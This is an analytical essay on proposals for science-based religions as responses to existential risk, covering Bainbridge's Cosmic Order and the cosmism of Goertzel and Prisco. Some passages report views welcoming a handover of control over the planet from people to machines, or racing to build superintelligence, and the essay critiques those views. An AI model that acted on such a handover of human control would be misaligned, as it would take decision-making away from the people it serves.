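# Religious and Quasi-Religious Movements as Responses to Existential Technological Risk

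## What the proposals claim and how they can be tested

Since the early 1980s, a few sociologists, AI researchers and futurists have proposed that humanity needs a new kind of religion to get through the arrival of dangerous technologies. They imagine a movement with the emotional force, community and rituals of a religion, and its hope in the face of death, but with teachings drawn from science. Such a movement might persuade people to change their lives when a policy paper never would.

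The American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge offered the boldest version in *Religion for a Galactic Civilization 2.0*, a revision of an essay he first published in 1982. He argued that science and technology would tend to bring about their own destruction unless a "firm, transcendent rudder like religion" controlled them. He sketched a movement called the Cosmic Order to fill that role, though he admitted that this was wild speculation.

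The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) made a milder proposal in *A Cosmist Manifesto*. He offered his own philosophy, modern cosmism, as a world-view that also gives concrete guidance on how to live, and he conceded that nobody could prove it correct. He argued that people should adopt it because today's standard world-views would "fail terribly as guides" once technology let minds grow beyond the limits of the human brain. In *Cosmism as Old-Style Philosophy* (2009), one of the blog entries that the book grew out of, he wrote that religion is useful in practice in a way that academic philosophy is not, but that no existing religion would be much help in a world of human-level AI. A reader objected in the comments that it was a mistake to dismiss centuries of religious work on what people must become before they can handle godlike powers.

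### The main terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe. Bainbridge feared, among other futures, a world government that keeps the whole species docile with drugs, genetic engineering and electronic control of the brain. That would also be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

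Bainbridge had spaceflight and nuclear weapons in mind. Later proposals concern superintelligence, an artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is a cognitive task, such an intelligence could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) built on Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He predicted a period, the Singularity, in which AI would improve so fast that changes in human affairs could not be forecast. Science-fiction writers had once felt able to write about human empires spanning the planets, he noted, but now found that even those belonged to a future they could not foresee. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

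Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. The inventor Ray Kurzweil hopes that people will scan their brains into computers and outlive their bodies. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) estimated that the movement had about 5,000 members worldwide, though she thought its ideas had spread much further.

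Scholars use the term new religious movement for recent religions, such as Scientology, that fall outside the established ones. Morgan Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, attributes part of Scientology's novelty to its combining ordinary religious concerns with the language of technology and therapy. A quasi-religion does some of what religions do, such as giving meaning, ritual and hope, but has no god or doesn't claim to be a religion. A nationalist party with martyrs, anthems and holy days would be an example.

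Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will soon end and a transformed one will replace it. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but the idea extends well beyond Christianity. The Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements cites the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, whose followers mixed Buddhist and Christian hopes and nearly brought down China's Qing dynasty.

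Whether millennialism requires belief in God depends on how it is defined. The encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements* quotes the historian Norman Cohn's classic test, under which believers expect a salvation that is collective, on this earth, imminent, total and miraculous. A hopeful believer in the Singularity can meet all of these criteria except the last. Later scholars have loosened the test, and the dictionary produced by the research centre CenSAMM now includes secular movements. CenSAMM describes a "technological millenarianism" in which new technology brings about the perfected world that Christians expect from the return of Jesus.

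### What counts as a religion

The same difficulty affects the word religion itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* separates two types of definition. Some scholars define religion by the kind of reality its members believe in. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor, for example, set the minimum at "belief in spiritual beings". Others define it by the part it plays in people's lives, as the sociologist Émile Durkheim and the theologian Paul Tillich did without requiring a god. Durkheim counted any system of practices that unites people in a single moral community, and Tillich counted any dominant concern that organises a person's values.

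A hypothetical circle of transhumanists meets every week to read Kurzweil aloud. Its members marry one another, sign up to have their bodies frozen for future revival, and choose careers to hasten the Singularity. None of them believes in spirits, so the circle is not a religion by Tylor's definition, but it is by Durkheim's and Tillich's. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz required both a way of life and a picture of the overall shape of reality. His answer would depend on whether the members had a view of the cosmos and humanity's place in it or only a plan for living longer.

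A movement that calls a machine a god is not necessarily a religion. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack has proposed that religion concerns non-empirical things that no empirical thing has produced. That definition would exclude the AI Godhead of Way of the Future. According to Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, this church told the American tax authorities that computer hardware and software would bring its deity into being. Gregory Jordan (2006), who argued for designing religions of this kind in *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion*, instead broadened the meaning of "supernatural". As Tirosh-Samuelson quotes him, future beings could be "supernatural" in the sense of having the fullest powers that nature allows.

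How religion is defined affects the argument as well as which movements count as religions. Bainbridge reasoned that religion has a future because every human society has had one. If religion means whatever holds a group together, that observation is true by definition and gives no reason to expect a new religion to take hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, religion appears universal under functional definitions because of how they define it, and some people past and present have had no views about an afterlife, supernatural beings or metaphysics.

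A second problem is that the proposers want religion's functions, such as solidarity, discipline, and willingness to work for a goal generations away, but the record they appeal to comes largely from religions with a God. Bainbridge cites scholarship on how religion helped modern science to arise, and that scholarship concerns Christians. The functions may survive if science replaces the religious content. Bainbridge himself half doubted this, since he thought only a promise to overcome death would motivate people enough, and he proposed that technology should fulfill that promise.

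Many scholars of new religious movements no longer try to separate religions from other movements. Shipley cites the historian J. Gordon Melton's view that no single checklist can cover the variety of new religions, and recommends watching how a movement creates authority, meaning, community and ritual. This approach is more useful for judging the proposals, because whether a group's members stay and what they do matter more than its tax status.

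### Building, restraining and reconciling

A movement can urge people to build a risky technology, urge them to hold back, or help them accept its arrival. All three kinds of movement could draw on the same religious motivation, but they would affect the danger very differently.

Bainbridge's religion centers on building. He wanted humanity to settle other worlds before it destroyed itself or stagnated permanently, and he thought it had a few decades to do so. Before him, the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov had likewise held that humanity had a duty to build the means of resurrecting the dead.

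The clearest model for a religion of restraint comes from fiction. In Fritz Leiber's novel *Gather, Darkness!*, which Bainbridge discusses, scientists invent a religion to hold humanity in a kind of medieval stillness after a future war threatens the species with destruction. They fake its miracles with angel-shaped aircraft and rays that produce emotions. Vinge gave a reason to think that no such effort could work on AI. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law or custom against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a serious objection to a religion of restraint confined to one country. It is a weaker objection to a faith that reached all the competitors, though no religion in history has done that.

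Teaching people to accept a technology starts to look attractive if nobody can stop it. Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* quotes Way of the Future on "a peaceful and respectful transition" of control over the planet from people to machines. Goertzel hoped that cosmism would "help nurse us through the transition", and since he also builds AI systems, his movement encourages the technology while preparing people for it. Acceptance lowers the risk if the danger is that people will fight over the change, but it does nothing about danger from the machines themselves and may quiet people who would have objected.

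These attitudes resemble types of millennial movement that scholars already distinguish. The Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements describes progressive, avertive and catastrophic types, which it takes from the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger. Members of progressive movements work to perfect the world, members of avertive movements believe the right response can still prevent the catastrophe, and members of catastrophic movements believe the present order has to be destroyed before anything better can come. The dictionary adds that the types overlap in practice. This is a worry for anyone designing such a movement, because followers who are taught that disaster is avoidable may still come to welcome it.

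### The four claims

Whichever direction a proposal takes, it depends on four claims:

1. Secular institutions do not supply enough motivation to deal with the greatest risks.
2. People can found a science-based religion and make it grow.
3. Its teaching would change what people think and do.
4. The change would lower the risk.

If someone gave each of the four claims a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be 1 in 16. The claim about secular institutions differs from the others because, if it is false, a science-based religion might still work but nobody would need it.

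That claim can be checked against theory and against what governments, companies and secular campaigns have achieved without religious help. Bainbridge held that ordinary social and economic forces would not carry humanity to the stars, but his own history complicates this view. He described the movement that produced the first space rockets as entirely secular, a small group of enthusiasts who got armies to pay for their rockets by presenting them as weapons. With AI, any lack of motivation cannot be a lack of motivation to build. Vinge expected progress to continue even if every government were terrified of it. A religion would have to supply the patience and care that competition does not.

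The best evidence on whether such a religion can grow is how many people joined the groups that have actually been founded, how long they stayed, and what happened when the founder left. Bainbridge was optimistic because he thought that the decline of the old churches leaves room for new ones, and that people without a religious affiliation are unusually open to unorthodox supernatural beliefs. But recruits drawn to the supernatural may not want a scientific religion. Bainbridge recommended science fiction as a source of doctrine partly because it is "drenched in occult and pseudoscientific ideas", which suggests he expected that the religion would have to be somewhat less scientific to grow. His project also needs centuries, whereas Tirosh-Samuelson cites a description of new religious movements as loosely organised groups that nearly always centre on a charismatic leader and face collapse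 when that leader dies or is discredited.

Evidence on whether teaching changes attitudes and conduct comes from surveys, experiments, and measurements of opinion before and after religious leaders have spoken on an issue. Surveys are the easiest to find but the hardest to interpret. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a survey by Matthew Billet and colleagues of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. Respondents who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater danger in the world and supported more extreme action against it, while those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. Beliefs about the end and attitudes to risk appear to be related, but a survey cannot show that a preacher who changed the beliefs would change the attitudes, because people may choose beliefs that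 suit their existing politics. Experiments can test whether changing a belief changes an attitude, but they study small changes in belief over short periods. Neither method provides much evidence about what people do years later.

The claim that the change would lower the risk is the hardest to test, because nobody can compare the extinction rates of civilisations with and without a cosmic religion. Researchers can only test it indirectly, by asking whether a movement altered a law, a research programme or a company's decisions, and whether that alteration plausibly made people safer. They can also look for harm. Case reports of violence and breakdown in groups that expected the end show that intense belief can be dangerous, but not how often it is, since groups that wait quietly get little attention. The sociologist James Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic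 threats*, argued that millennial expectation biases how people assess catastrophic risks and what they do about them, so a movement could motivate its members more while directing their efforts less well.

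## Bainbridge's argument for a cosmic religion

Bainbridge's essay joins two lines of his own research. In a history, *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), he argued that the space age owed its start largely to a small social movement rather than to ordinary commercial, military or scientific motives. With the sociologist Rodney Stark he also developed a general theory of why religions exist. The Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco (2007), in *Religions for a Galactic Civilization*, who later adopted the idea himself, quoted the 1982 version of the essay, which called for a "Church of God Galactic". By 2009 Bainbridge had renamed it the Cosmic Order. The revised argument has five steps:

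1. Soon after a species masters nuclear physics and biological engineering, it either destroys itself or settles into permanent stasis.
2. Settling other worlds would avoid both fates, but ordinary economic and political interests will not pay for it in time.
3. Only a movement with goals beyond everyday life could direct enough of a society's resources to the task.
4. Religion will always be there to supply such a movement, because it answers desires that technology cannot yet satisfy.
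5. People should therefore build religions that favour science and spaceflight.

### Why ordinary motives fall short

Bainbridge disagreed with advocates of spaceflight who trust that humanity's aggressive, exploring nature will carry it to the stars. He thought the same nature would cause a war first, because small groups gain power and property faster by fighting their neighbours than by crossing space. A species that tamed its aggression would survive but would no longer have much reason to leave home. He therefore thought humanity had only a few decades to start expanding into space.

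Bainbridge gave no strong reason to think that these are the only two outcomes. A society might control its weapons and remain open to change. One reader of the 2009 version pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had judged a static future society improbable.

Bainbridge's economic argument was stronger. In *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002), he reviewed the usual motives for spaceflight and found that people could satisfy nearly all of them close to Earth or with robots. Communications, weather and spy satellites stay in nearby orbits, and robot probes can reach any part of the solar system. Earth has plenty of almost every useful element, so importing ore from Mars would not be profitable. Population pressure would not drive colonization either, because most countries rich enough to build colonies were heading for population decline.

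The American public was also lukewarm about spending on space. In the General Social Survey, a recurring poll of randomly sampled Americans, 7.8% wanted more money for space in 1973 and 10.8% in 1998. Bainbridge calculated that at this rate a majority would agree in about 2325. But he called this projection indefensible because support rose and fell with events, reaching 18.9% in 1988, when the Space Shuttle returned to flight after the Challenger disaster.

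Bainbridge was too pessimistic about the technology, as private companies have since built reusable rockets and cut the cost of reaching orbit. But nobody has settled another world, and his point about motives still looks sound. His survey of motives is about colonies, however, and voters who won't pay for a town on Mars may still pay to prevent a disaster at home. The survey therefore gives only weak support to the wider claim that secular institutions cannot deal with great risks.

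### The missing visitors

Bainbridge looked for further evidence beyond Earth. He reasoned that if other civilisations had passed safely through the dangerous period, some should have reached Earth by now.

To show this he imagined very slow colonists. Their ships travel at a thousandth of the speed of light, and their colonies lie 25 light years apart, so each voyage takes 25,000 years. A new colony then builds up its economy for 1,000 years before it launches ships of its own, which brings each step to 26,000 years. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, or 4,000 steps:

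4,000 × 26,000 years = 104 million years

That is less than 1% of the age of the galaxy. Large changes to the assumptions still give a short crossing by astronomical standards. If each colony needed 10,000 years to prepare instead of 1,000, the crossing would take 140 million years. With the original preparation time and ships ten times faster, it would take 14 million. The assumption that some colonies at the frontier always want to continue is shakier. The calculation doesn't show that any civilisation would keep going through 4,000 launches.

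Bainbridge conjectured from the absence of alien visitors that something usually stops societies from spreading between the stars, and as a sociologist he suspected a social cause. He acknowledged other possibilities. Aliens may have set Earth aside as a reserve, as in A. E. van Vogt's story "Asylum". Humanity may be the first spacefaring species in its region, since some species has to be. Starflight may also be unworkable, because a universe that allows intelligent life need not allow travel between stars.

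He also assumed that life arises on many planets and that a good share of them produce technological civilisations. If either is extremely rare, that alone would explain the silence, and we could learn nothing about societies from the silence.

Bainbridge's own theory of religion raises a further difficulty. He held that religion will arise in every intelligent species that lives in societies and has strong desires its technology cannot satisfy. If so, the silent civilisations had religions too, and those religions didn't bring anyone here. Bainbridge could answer that most religions are of the wrong kind and that only a rare faith would build ships. The founder of the Hare Krishna movement, for example, recommended yoga for visiting other planets. Bainbridge admitted that success would take "a kind of lucky insanity". This answer is consistent, but it means that the silence of other civilisations,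 his best evidence for the danger, is also evidence that his remedy almost never works.

### The rocket enthusiasts as a precedent

The third step rests mainly on the early history of rocketry. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in America and Hermann Oberth in the German-speaking world worked out the ideas. Small volunteer societies formed around them, and organisers such as Wernher von Braun and Sergei Korolev then secured military funding.

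Bainbridge thought this succeeded only because of its timing. Early atomic bombs were heavy, so the superpowers built missiles large enough to lift spacecraft too. If the Germans had developed their V-2 rocket a little later, he argued, cruise missiles would have become the main long-range carriers of atomic weapons in the 1950s. Engineers would then have made the bombs lighter before anyone needed a big rocket, and the largest missiles could have put only tiny satellites into orbit.

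Historians have questioned how much the enthusiasts mattered. Bainbridge acknowledged that Michael Neufeld and Walter McDougall gave more weight to the needs of the German war machine and to Soviet faith in technology, but he replied that they were describing later phases and that the movement was crucial at the very beginning. Frank Winter, a historian at the National Air and Space Museum, took a milder view. According to the National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier*, he concluded that the early societies' greatest contribution was to create a kind of lobby for spaceflight before the space age. The same history gives an example that favours Bainbridge. In 1936 a few enthusiasts and students in Pasadena began testing rockets, and their project grew into the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which later ran many of America's planetary missions.

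So a small group can sometimes steer large institutions. But this is one case, and Bainbridge chose it because it succeeded. He conceded that the moderate pro-space groups founded after the Apollo programme had achieved no significant breakthroughs. The rocket enthusiasts were secular, so their success does not show that a movement of this kind needs a religion.

The precedent is also awkward for anyone worried about human survival, because the movement that opened the way to space made nuclear war more dangerous. Von Braun's team developed the V-2 for Nazi Germany, and long-range missiles later made it possible to destroy a distant country within an hour.

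Bainbridge wrote that any species that goes on permitting radical movements "will produce nuclear Nazis and blow itself up". Yet the Cosmic Order would itself be a radical movement, and he wanted it to hold society to expansion "without permitting divergence from its great plan". He hoped speed would resolve the contradiction, because humanity would spread out before the radicals could ruin it and would grow peaceful afterwards. He did not explain how a society could allow the Cosmic Order while keeping dangerous movements out. A movement strong enough to forbid divergence for centuries would also resemble the stifling world government he feared.

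### Compensators and the room for new religions

The fourth step rests on the theory that Bainbridge built with Stark. Hak explains in *Compensators (General And Specific Compensators)* that people seek rewards and try to give up little for them. Some rewards are scarce, and others, such as eternal life, seem attainable only in the distant future or in another world. People then accept a substitute, which Stark and Bainbridge called a compensator, and treat it as if it were the reward. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Stark, Rodney* defines a compensator as a promise of a future reward that nobody can test empirically.

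Compensators differ in scope. A healer's charm against back pain is a specific compensator, which Hak associates with magic, while a promise of heaven is a general one, which he associates with religion. General compensators are safer for the people who offer them, because a patient can notice that his back still hurts, but no living person can check whether the dead have reached heaven.

The theory implies that secularisation limits itself. As churches adapt to modern society, some members break away to form stricter groups, called sects. People with no church still have the desires that religion addresses, so they become potential recruits for cults, the sociologists' term for religions that are new to a society. Bainbridge predicted that where churches grow weak, cults and occultism "will explode to fill the spiritual vacuum".

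Stark and Bainbridge supported this with maps, using North American and European data to show that cults were most active where conventional churches seemed weakest. Weaver (1985), in *Cult Consumption in Canada*, summarised this finding and then questioned the assumptions behind it. Migration might also explain the pattern. Bainbridge himself noted that moving house cuts people off from their congregations and that successful new religions recruit people who have just moved. A region full of newcomers might therefore have weak churches and many cults even if neither caused the other.

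Data on individuals avoid part of this problem. *A Test of the Stark-Bainbridge Theory of Affiliation with Religious Cults* (1996) used a survey of 12,415 Americans to predict who belonged to a church, a sect, a cult or no religion. The predictors included education, recent turning points in life and the strength of local churches. With some exceptions, the results supported the theory. For instance, people with less to lose by being unconventional were more likely to join cults and sects.

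The historical evidence supports Bainbridge less. *Cult Membership in the Roaring Twenties* (Stark, Bainbridge and Kent, 1981) found that cult activity in America was remarkably stable between the 1920s and the 1970s. This stability is hard to reconcile with an explosion in cult activity, unless the churches were no weaker at the end than at the start.

Other sociologists attacked the theory itself. Wallis and Bruce (1984), in *The Stark-Bainbridge Theory of Religion*, argued that it had internal difficulties and unwarranted assumptions, and that its own evidence, examined closely, counted against it. Swatos (1991), in *Cultural-Historical Factors in Religious Economies*, doubted that the model adequately explained Canada's 1981 census. The sociologist Reginald Bibby, who had polled Canadians since the mid-1970s, found that most still identified with their parents' denomination (Christianity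 Today, *The Renaissance of Religion in Canada*), so many people who stop going to church are not looking for a new one.

Even where there is room for new religions, they usually stay small. Bainbridge counted thirteen flying-saucer religions in a 1978 encyclopedia and called them all "quite insignificant". The churches that follow Emanuel Swedenborg, an eighteenth-century visionary who reported contact with beings on other planets, had about 6,500 American members in 1926 and had lost 60% of them by 1970. A Swedenborgian minister replied to the essay that his own branch was still growing. Stark remarked in *The Basis of Mormon Success* that nearly every case study of a new religious movement was about a group that had failed or soon would.

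The likely recruits may not fit the theory either. Bainbridge expected spiritual seekers who were open to the supernatural, but the people who already share his goals are mostly atheists or agnostics. *Transhumanism* (Cimino, 2011) reports surveys from the work of the anthropologist Abou Farman in which atheists and agnostics make up 72% to 85% of the members of transhumanist and similar groups. A cosmic church might attract different people, since those groups mostly present themselves as secular.

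### Rebirth as a reward

The Cosmic Order would offer its members another life. A computer would record each member's memories, personality, skills and genes. The record would go into a large database, and a spacecraft or radio beam would later carry it to another star. A colony there would rebuild the person in a young body, and the process could then repeat.

Bainbridge started the recording work himself, and by 2002 he had written eight software modules containing 15,600 questionnaire items, which together took 31,200 measurements of a person. He also wanted members to write an autobiography, to undergo intense challenges while instruments monitored their responses, and perhaps to write a novel about the life they hoped to lead on the new world. The later Terasem movement collects similar records, which it calls mindfiles.

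Bainbridge argued that members would have to earn rebirth by helping to build the interstellar civilisation, because there would be fewer new places for each existing person as the settled region expanded. The number of settled worlds grows with the cube of the region's radius, but only worlds near its surface can reach empty systems, and the surface area grows with the square of the radius.

Bainbridge's own travel figures imply that the shortage would be severe. The frontier would advance 25 light years every 26,000 years, or about one light year per thousand years. Once the settled region had a radius of 1,000 light years, worlds settled in the last thousand years would make up only about 0.3% of the total. If every world held the same number of people and only worlds in their first thousand years took in the reborn, at most about three people in a thousand could be living a second life.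 Faster ships would help, but Bainbridge had promised at least one more life to everyone who contributed.

The promise also depends on strangers, because each generation would revive its predecessors in the hope that later generations would do the same for it. Workers similarly pay for today's pensions and expect their own in turn. They can trust a pension scheme because they see pensioners being paid, but the first members of the Cosmic Order would have to trust the arrangement for centuries without seeing anybody revived. The promise would therefore be a compensator as Stark and Bainbridge defined the term.

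### Would the recording be you?

Bainbridge argued that a person is a pattern rather than a particular set of atoms, because the details of the body change from day to day while the individual persists. This is a fair reason to think that the atoms don't matter, but in ordinary life each day's mind grows directly out of the previous day's. A colonist created from a file, perhaps thousands of years after the original died, would lack that continuity. Anyone who thinks survival requires a continuous body or stream of consciousness will see the colonist as a new person with somebody else's memories.

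The problem is worse because Bainbridge suggested that people who made extraordinary contributions might live several lives at once in different solar systems. If two colonists come from the same recording and one dies, the other is still alive, so they cannot be the same person, and neither has a better claim to be the original. A believer could reply that having such successors is as good as surviving. Perhaps it is, but Bainbridge promised that the Cosmic Order "will save your soul", which sounds like more than leaving good copies behind.

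Present recordings also capture little of a person, and Bainbridge called them low-fidelity. By 2002 Steven Spielberg's foundation had spent $175 million on videotaping more than 52,000 Holocaust survivors, and Bainbridge estimated that the same effort could have captured much of the personality of one individual. He also proposed correcting people's flaws when rebuilding them, but warned that too much editing would produce someone else. Yet he expected small improvements to add up over millions of years until people became godlike, and it is hard to see how the original person would survive that much editing.

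These doubts matter more for keeping the religion scientific than for recruitment. People can work for a reward that they are wrong about, but members who respect evidence will ask whether the recordings work. Scientology, a science-flavoured religion, faced that kind of question about its "clear" status, which is meant to mark freedom from mental troubles. In *To Be Perfectly Clear*, Bainbridge and Stark (1985) concluded that the church did not solve its members' problems but ended their "freedom to complain".

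### Launching many movements

Bainbridge's later statements on designing religions vary in confidence. In 2002 he conceded that few people would accept a radically new religion and that space religions would probably try to explore the galaxy through ritual instead of spaceflight. He hoped instead that a "Starbase movement", named after his planned database of personalities, would use technology to meet needs that religion had once met. He noted that Christianity had been one cult among many in the Roman Empire, and argued that optimists should therefore launch many space movements and hope that one succeeded.

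Bainbridge's encyclopedia entry *Space Flight* describes a real attempt at a cosmic religion, the Terran Order, whose founders set out in the 1990s to create a community of adepts who would guide humanity to the stars. The order's website offered software for archiving a mind. Bainbridge left open whether doctrines tied to science would be more persuasive than those of the old religions. By 2009 he was calling for several "really aggressive, attractive space religions", each suited to a different part of the population.

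Launching many movements makes sense if most of them will fail, but it also raises the chance that one will be dangerous. By Bainbridge's own account, a single radical movement with nuclear weapons could end the human species.

### From spaceflight to AI

Prisco suggested in 2007 that an updated essay would call for a transhumanist movement instead of a spaceflight one. Applying the argument to superintelligence extends it, because Bainbridge mentioned AI mostly as a tool for bringing recorded people back to life. In 2002 he predicted that governments would ban advanced AI on Earth and suggested that researchers might have to continue on the Moon or Mars, beyond the reach of "terrestrial religions and governments". A faith built on that plan would help AI developers escape regulation.

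Bainbridge's reasoning does not apply well to AI either. AI, unlike space colonies, already has paying backers, so the second step of the argument would have to be about caution. Distant colonies might survive a nuclear war on Earth, but they would be much less safe from a hostile superintelligence, which could use the same ships and radio links as the colonists. Bainbridge also wanted humanity to hurry, which is poor advice if the danger comes from building something before anyone knows how to control it.

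## Modern cosmism and its answers to superintelligence

The cosmists who came after Bainbridge focused mainly on AI, and two of them, Goertzel and Hugo de Garis, built it professionally. Both expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and intelligence to spread beyond Earth, but they disagreed about whether humanity would survive to see it.

### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

Modern cosmism's nearest thing to a creed began on a mailing list. Prisco drafted some principles for a small group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and Goertzel edited and extended them for *A Cosmist Manifesto*. The Ten Cosmist Convictions run roughly as follows:

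1. People will merge with technology faster and faster. Some will stay human, with many more options, and others will become new kinds of intelligence.
2. Humanity will build conscious AI and learn to move human minds into computers, a process called uploading. Anyone who leaves biology behind will be able to live indefinitely.
3. Humanity will spread to the stars and merge with other species it meets there.
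4. It will build virtual worlds for conscious beings to live in, and the line between these and the physical world will disappear.
5. It will learn to engineer space and time in ways that nobody can yet imagine.
6. That engineering will deliver most of what religions have promised. It will even bring dead people back to life, by copying them out of the past.
7. Minds will come to shape the cosmos more than any other force does, and will steer where it goes.
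8. Technology will greatly reduce scarcity, and new kinds of self-regulation will stop the creation of minds from exhausting the resources of the cosmos.
9. New ethical systems will emerge, with the spread of joy, growth and freedom among their principles.
10. Humans and their successors will have deeper and richer experiences than people can have now.

Prisco explained that "will" in the ten convictions expresses intention, not inevitability. Cosmists want these outcomes, think they can achieve them and mean to try. The list is therefore a programme of work, and it gives no evidence that the work will turn out well. The only danger it mentions, in the eighth conviction, is that too many new minds might use up the universe's resources. It does not mention that an AI might harm the people who built it.

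### A philosophy for people who might be uploaded

Goertzel thought existing world-views would fail as guides because technology would soon turn some very abstract questions into practical ones. Suppose a hospital offers to move a dying woman's mind into a computer. She needs to know whether the resulting mind would be her. Goertzel thought this depends on whether her patterns of thought continue without a break. If the hospital replaced her brain with a digital simulation one neuron at a time, he saw little to worry about. He had a lower opinion of building a mind from her writings and videos, which is close to what Bainbridge proposed, because the new mind might not feel like a continuation of hers.

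The same test limits how fast a person can improve. Goertzel imagined living for a billion years and changing by 1% each year. If the changes compound, less than 1% of the original person is left after about 460 years. He was willing to call this survival if the person feels continuous at every stage. A mind that changed too quickly would in effect die, and a new mind would take over its body.

These answers are useful, but they don't show that the older world-views fail. Philosophers have argued about such cases since John Locke in the seventeenth century, and Goertzel himself drew on Buddhism and on the American philosopher Charles Peirce. His case against religions that centre on heaven and hell is stronger, since a promise of heaven may matter less to people who don't expect to die.

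Goertzel called cosmism a "science-friendly philosophy". He argued that scientists prefer simpler explanations but cannot prove scientifically that they should, or even what counts as simple. He concluded that everyone relies on some acts of faith, and that a good philosophy organises them to support scientific work.

Some of Goertzel's own acts of faith are far from mainstream science. He held that everything that exists has some form of awareness, and that the universe as a whole quite likely does too. He also wrote that he had once put the odds that psychic powers are real at 50-50, but raised them to 90-10 after reading a book by the science writer Damien Broderick and the research it cites. Most scientists reject that research. Goertzel set no test of belief for cosmists, so a recruit could ignore these views, but they show how easily a philosophy that starts from science can depart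 from it.

### What should replace religion

Goertzel believed that religion was fading as technology spread, and he was mostly glad. But he thought religion gave people things that science did not, such as a feeling of connection to something beyond themselves and a way to focus the power of positive thinking. He also admired how believers help one another and campaign together. He proposed cosmism, which he insisted was not a religion, as a "post-religion" that could supply some of the same benefits without the superstition. He wrote that combining transhumanism with Unitarianism, a liberal church whose members need not believe in God, would come close to it.

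He was less sure what cosmists would do when they met. He imagined a cross between the Burning Man festival, with more technology and fewer drugs, and a futurist conference with fewer speeches. That sounded fun to him but lacked the sense of purpose of a religious service. He thought a group whose members helped one another achieve great things might do better.

Goertzel also predicted that there would never be "a Cosmist Church of any size or influence". He argued that rigid sets of ideas are especially good at organising people, whereas Cosmism is open-ended. His example was the early Christian world, where many loosely organised Gnostic sects had interesting ideas but Catholicism outlasted them because its beliefs suited an authoritarian structure that recruited well. Instead of a church, he hoped for a confederation, perhaps inside an existing futurist organisation, whose members would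 accept that their philosophy might soon look as quaint as ancestor worship.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a science-based religion to grow large enough to protect humanity. Goertzel's history is selective, since many rigid sects have also vanished, but he identified a real difficulty. People who expect to discard their beliefs within a few decades are unlikely to make large sacrifices for them, though the same openness probably makes them less dangerous.

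Prisco was more comfortable with religious language. In *Book Review*, Prisco (2010) endorsed every word of the *Manifesto* but went "one little step further", proposing cosmism as a meta-religion, a loose framework that people could combine with their existing faith. In *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism*, Prisco (2015) put technological resurrection at the centre of cosmism, as Fedorov had. He hoped that the prospect of meeting dead relatives again would comfort his grandchildren's generation as the Christian afterlife had comforted his grandfather's. In a later draft, Turing Church's *Religion for Spaceship Earth*, he described a super-intelligent "cosmic operating system" that keeps pushing the universe toward quality, an idea close to belief in God.

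### Goertzel on the danger of AI

The *Manifesto* contains both caution and bravado. In the chapter on building "gods", Goertzel admitted that nobody thoroughly understood the risks and said that cosmists did not favour rushing in. In the chapter on superhuman AI, he wrote that people cannot know what such a mind would do, that growth always carries risk, and that cosmists should manage the risk without being faint-hearted. He concluded that people should design the AI with proper values and then "bring it on", but did not say how anyone would check that the values were right.

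He argued for speed mainly because of competition. Many groups are working on dangerous inventions without coordination, and many of those groups have military goals, so the most ethical course may be for well-meaning people to develop the inventions first. He wrote that a wise and benevolent committee in control of all technology would almost surely handle them very differently. He also raised the possibility that humans are too unreliable to handle such technologies at all and need an "AI babysitter" to do it for them.

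This argument assumes the well-meaning group knows how to make its AI safe. If nobody knows how, a benevolent team that wins the race causes the same disaster as a malevolent one, only sooner. Racing also leaves less time for the further study Goertzel himself said was necessary.

He wrote that cosmism favours transforming humans, by their own choice, into something more joyful, and that wiping them out by force would violate one of its basic values. But he did not treat the survival of humanity as the highest good, and he would choose a joyful, free world without humans over a static, fascist world of humans. He thought this choice extremely unlikely to arise, and he doubted that anyone could guarantee human welfare after the Singularity.

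Someone once asked Goertzel whether he would stop his work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people. He replied that a path leading to massive destruction is probably a poor one and that researchers can probably find a better one. He called this approach "obsoleting the dilemma". It is often sensible, since engineers do find ways around trade-offs, but here it avoids the question of what he would do if there were no better path, or if nobody found one in time.

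Individual choice does not settle the matter either. A woman can decline to upload her own mind, and others can respect that decision, but a superintelligence that somebody else builds will affect her whether she agrees or not.

Goertzel's position had changed little by 2025, when he wrote the essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book called for an international halt to the race for superintelligence. Goertzel argued that an AI's values depend on how people build and raise it, and he favoured open, decentralised development over a halt.

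### Prisco and full speed ahead

Prisco went further in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)* (2024). Effective accelerationism, a movement that started on the social network X, wants companies to develop AI as fast as they can. Prisco supported it, though he wanted a version "with a human face". He dismissed fear of AI as something that politicians and the media stir up to control people. He called proposals to stop AI "ridiculous and even dangerous", arguing that they would leave the technology to China and to terrorist groups.

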